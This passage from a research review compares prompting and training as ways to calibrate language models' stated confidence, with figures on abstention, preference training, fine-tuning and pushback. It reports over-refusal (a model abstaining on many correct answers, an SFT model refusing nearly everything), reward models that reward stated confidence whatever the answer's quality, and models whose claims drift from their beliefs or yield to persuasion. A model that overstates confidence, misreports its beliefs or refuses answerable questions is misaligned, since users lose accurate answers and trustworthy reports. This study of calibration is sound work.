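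Its calibration error on SimpleQA is on par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451) but not that of Grok-4 (0.307), although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. They simply asked all the untrained models for a confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. The study therefore compares training with a simple confidence prompt, and doesn't show how well those models would follow a threshold instruction.

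### Figures for released models

In the same study, calibration error varied widely among several commercial models from 2025. On BeyondAIME, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy (52.7% and 54.4%) but calibration errors of 0.164 and 0.431, respectively. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.098.

These figures come from different models, so they do not separate the effect of training from that of prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, is a closer comparison because the researchers ran the same model with and without thinking. Turning on thinking, which a user can do without further training, lowered its calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.318 to 0.200, while accuracy hardly changed (29.9% and 30.8%).

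### The cost of abstaining too much

Caution can remove more right answers than wrong ones. In another part of the GPT-4o experiment, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option. These are the results on the same 1,000 questions:

| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
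| Must choose an answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| May abstain, with the warning | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

For every 100 questions, the model gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times the reward for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

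Error rate alone can also mislead, because it doesn't show how often a system answers. At a threshold of 85%, Terven and colleagues' confidence filter let through two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers. Both were right, so its error rate was zero. The trained judge let through about 420 answers to the same questions, and 89% of them were right. The filter had the lower error rate, but it was almost useless at that threshold.

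Marking the doubtful parts of an answer is less drastic than withholding all of it. Wu and colleagues also trained their model to attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution, although they could grade only the final answer. Multiplying the step confidences into an overall confidence gave poor results for individual steps. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, so a wrong solution can get a suitably low overall confidence even though every step has a fairly high one.

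Using the lowest step confidence as the overall figure worked better, because the model then has to give at least one step a low confidence to report low overall confidence. With GPT-5 judging which steps were right, this version raised AUROC for single steps from 0.617 to 0.788 and lowered calibration error from 0.456 to 0.258. Readers could then see the whole solution and check the least certain steps first.

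## Whether the gains survive later training, reworded prompts and pushback

Most experiments so far tested models straight after calibration training, on one question at a time. In practice, developers train models further, and users word requests in their own way and argue with the answers. Few studies directly compare prompted and trained models under these conditions. There seem to be none on later training and a few small ones on rewording. The nearest study on pushback compares prompted models with a separately trained probe.

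### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the usual evidence that training on human preferences damages calibration, concerns the model's internal probabilities. It doesn't show how this training affects the confidence a model states in its answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues took versions of Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B from before and after preference training and asked them to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a fairly wide range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave high scores.

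The researchers suspected the reward model, which learns from human choices between pairs of responses and then scores a language model's outputs during RL. To test this, they took pairs of preferred and rejected responses and added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the same response higher when it had a high confidence score than when it had a low one, even if it was a rejected response. RL with such a reward model rewards a language model for stating high confidence whether or not its answers are good.

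PPO-M and PPO-C correct this bias in PPO, a common RL algorithm. PPO-M retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

Adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence, and c is the stated confidence. If the recent average reward is 1, a response with r = 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 at 90% confidence and 1.1 at 10%. A response with r = 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% and 0.9 at 10%. Neither method needs an answer key. Both tie confidence to the reward model's scores, which only partly reflect correctness.

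The paper reports that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but its figures are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, apparently because accuracy rose. On GSM8K with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%. AUROC stayed near 0.5, so stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones before or after training. For Mistral 7B without written reasoning, ECE rose on five of six datasets, by less than 0.02 each time.

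Preference training therefore seems to push stated confidence up, which worsens ECE only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. RLVR has a similar effect. Ma and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B's average confidence climb from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The corrections to PPO helped, but on GSM8K without written reasoning, Llama's ECE was still 0.80 with PPO-C, compared with 0.88 with ordinary PPO. The PPO study compares kinds of training under the same prompts, so it doesn't test whether prompting holds up better.

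### Fine-tuning on a new task

A prompt does not protect calibration from later training, because that training changes the weights that determine how the model responds to the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA before and after fine-tuning. The Brier score generally worsened, in one case by 14.7 points with standard supervised fine-tuning. Some of this change could come from less accurate answers, which also raise the Brier score. The paper's gentler training method made the scores worsen less but did not prevent it.

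The damage may also depend on when training stops. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten passes through the data and measured calibration after each pass. One score, which measures how well confidence ranks answers, fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, which made it much less likely to say that it couldn't answer a question. But the model had apparently kept the information about which questions were answerable. A probe trained to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's activations still worked on the fine-tuned one, and about 60 training steps on suitable examples restored much of the lost behaviour.

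*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar split after preference training. The association between the facts available to a model and the claims it made fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Its beliefs, estimated from multiple-choice questions, did not deteriorate in the same way.

Shi and colleagues also compared prompting with training as ways to repair the damage. The table shows the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five test sets. A higher figure means the model refuses more selectively.

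| Repair (Llama 3.1 8B) | After fine-tuning on HotpotQA | After fine-tuning on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 points | 34.6 points |
| Examples in the prompt | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| SFT on examples of refusal | 33.4 | 23.7 |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Restoring selected weights (HCNR) | 42.6 | 46.2 |

The prompt made refusals less selective in both cases, and SFT did so in one. HCNR, the researchers' own method, resets the weights that matter most for admitting ignorance to their earlier values, then adjusts them to fit the rest of the model. It did best here and barely reduced accuracy on the new task.

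The study's other measure, an F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions, makes SFT look better than it was. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 67%. After the HotpotQA fine-tuning, the SFT model scored 68% on questions about non-existent concepts, and its refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions differed by only 9 points, so it had probably learned to refuse nearly everything.

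Shi and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model, so their results don't show how long the effects of calibration training last. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, CalibSFT's benefits survived a later round of RL, but the RL methods they used also reward calibration. A proper test would fine-tune a calibration-trained model and a copy without that training on the same unrelated task, then give the copy a good confidence prompt and compare the two. No such experiment has turned up in the literature from 2025 and 2026. Until one does, it is safer to train for calibration last.

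### New wordings and new scales

Evidence on rewording is mixed and comes mostly from models that were not trained for calibration. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied the confidence scale for six models on three datasets. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. The models' confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 20, and worse when the ends of the scale were compressed. The models kept choosing round numbers even when the range was irregular.

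*I-CALM* (2026) found almost no such sensitivity in GPT-4o mini. On PopQA, the model's calibration was similar across four paraphrases of the prompt and across different scales, including 0 to 20. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found an intermediate level of sensitivity. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the shift was below 0.10 for four of five models, and all five remained overconfident.

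A steady average can hide changes in individual answers, as Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of formats showed. Stated confidence also seems to depend more on the wording of the request for confidence than on the wording of the request for an answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, its robustness score was 0.913 when the researchers reworded the request for confidence and 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites a 2026 finding that chat models rate an answer more highly when it is presented as their own than as the user's.

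Training does better in the few direct comparisons with trained models, but the changes tested are fairly mild. Li and colleagues' trained Llama kept an advantage when it had to choose "high", "medium" or "low" instead of writing a percentage, and Damani and colleagues' model kept most of its calibration gain without the written analysis. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on numbers did not reliably help when models were asked to compare two questions. Training probably carries over better to a new label for confidence than to a new kind of question about it.

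### When someone disagrees

A well-calibrated model should lower its confidence when it hears a credible objection, by an amount that depends on the objector's reliability. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options, and a source that is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested models against this standard. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then read that another language model (in fact fictitious) with a stated accuracy had chosen the other one. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average by 2.6 times the Bayesian amount. Supporting advice moved it by only 1.1 times the Bayesian amount.

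Advice from a source with 50% accuracy on a two-option question provides no information, yet Gemma changed its answer more than half the time after receiving it, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. When Gemma could see its own first answer, the share of answers it changed under opposing advice fell from 85% to 39%. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, so stated confidence may behave differently.

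Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, did measure stated confidence. They asked three models TriviaQA questions, then tried to talk them out of their answers. Their trained alternative is a small probe that reads the model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. One version fits accuracy at each turn of the conversation separately, and the other pools all turns. These are the ECE figures before and after the first persuasive message:

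| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted number | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.264 → 0.309 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.198 → 0.281 | 0.150 → 0.255 | 0.307 → 0.362 |
| Probe, all turns pooled | 0.066 → 0.213 | 0.080 → 0.145 | 0.147 → 0.164 |
| Probe, each turn separately | 0.050 → 0.023 | 0.077 → 0.031 | 0.083 → 0.092 |

Only the probe fitted to each turn stayed well calibrated for all three models. The pooled probe had also trained on these conversations, but for Llama its error more than tripled after the persuasive message. Training on single questions, as nearly all the methods in earlier sections do, therefore gives little reason to expect good calibration on the second turn. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained to state its own confidence would do.

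Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the objection. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what a user does (asks again, agrees or objects) from any answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only asked again and accuracy stayed flat. The model had been overconfident, so this drop lowered its ECE, even though asking again added no information about whether its answer was correct.

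Supplying an answer had a much larger effect on the models' answers than asking again. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen repeated when asked again, further requests fixed two and a fresh chat fixed none. Stating the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, but plausible wrong answers also led the models to change many correct ones. When Tran let Qwen abstain, it did so on 94% of the repeated errors and on 62% of the correct answers it had kept.

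Asking a model to state its confidence may weaken its resistance to pushback. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that had to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer were easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Their confidence usually declined over several rounds before they changed their answers, so a falling score could serve as a warning.

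Adding a warning about persuasion to the prompt is an easy defence. Zhang and colleagues tested such a warning when they measured accuracy under pressure, and it did worse than two methods that used a confidence score. Only one of those methods took the score from their probe. None of these experiments measured whether an instruction to hedge, given once at the start, still affects a model's wording many turns later.

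### What training changes inside the model

How well trained confidence lasts may depend on what the training changed. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state its confidence after answering, using the same reward as RLCR. They trained another to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable.

For the stated confidence, they compared RL with prompting, SFT and rescaling on five sets of factual questions:

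| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers given above 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Untrained, asked whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Untrained, rescaled with one fitted number | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Untrained, rescaled separately for each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| SFT on a continuous target | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
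| SFT on four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| RL | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

RL did best on all three measures. Rescaling, which the ConfTuner comparison did not include, achieved more than half of RL's reduction in ECE without changing the weights. The last column overstates the benefit of any method that lowers confidence in general, because a model that wrote "27%" every time would score zero there.

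Guo and colleagues compared the model's word probabilities before and after RL and found that nearly all the difference was at the confidence number, with the reasoning largely unaffected. The geometry of the internal activations at that point also stayed almost the same. Before training, the model gave high numbers for both right and wrong answers, but afterwards it more often gave low numbers for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and that training taught it to report that signal, which fits similar evidence from ConfTuner and Rewarding Doubt.

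The marker required a larger change to the model, with later layers moving progressively further from the original. In training, a right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Accuracy over six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses that finished with a proper answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%, so much of the accuracy gain may come from better formatting.

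A reader can use a confidence number at the end of an answer to decide whether to trust it, while a marker in the middle can trigger a search before the model commits to an answer. When either signal could trigger a search, the model trained to state confidence answered 41.6% of questions correctly and searched on 48%. The marker model answered 40.9% correctly and searched on 61%. The untrained model, prompted for a confidence, answered 21.8% correctly and searched on only 13%.

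A reasoning model's confidence may be more informative late in its response. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after RL, a model's confidence before reasoning poorly predicts whether it will succeed, but its confidence after reasoning is more useful than that of models trained with any other method tested.

A small change at one point in the output could last, because training on other tasks would put little pressure on the confidence number. It could equally be fragile, because later updates may disturb the link between the internal signal and the number, much as fine-tuning suppressed admissions of ignorance in Shi and colleagues' experiment. The location of the change in the output doesn't settle this, because both of Guo and colleagues' training methods altered weights across the model, by similar amounts and in similar places, and other training could overwrite those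 changes. The main experiments didn't include further training or users who disagree, but they suggest that any damage would be fairly easy to repair, since the underlying signal would probably still be there.

### Upkeep

A prompt is easy to revise, but it must accompany every request. It also needs retesting on each new model, because wording that works on one model can fail on the next.

A trained model needs at most a short instruction to express its uncertainty, but the developer has to repeat the training when moving to a new base model. The developer can reuse the graded questions but not targets based on the old model's success rates, because a more accurate model trained on those targets would learn to understate its confidence. Repeating the work takes anywhere from minutes for ConfTuner to a week for Rewarding Doubt.

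Either way, the developer needs a set of graded questions to run after every update. The set should include several wordings of the confidence request and conversations in which the user objects, both when the model is right and when it is wrong.
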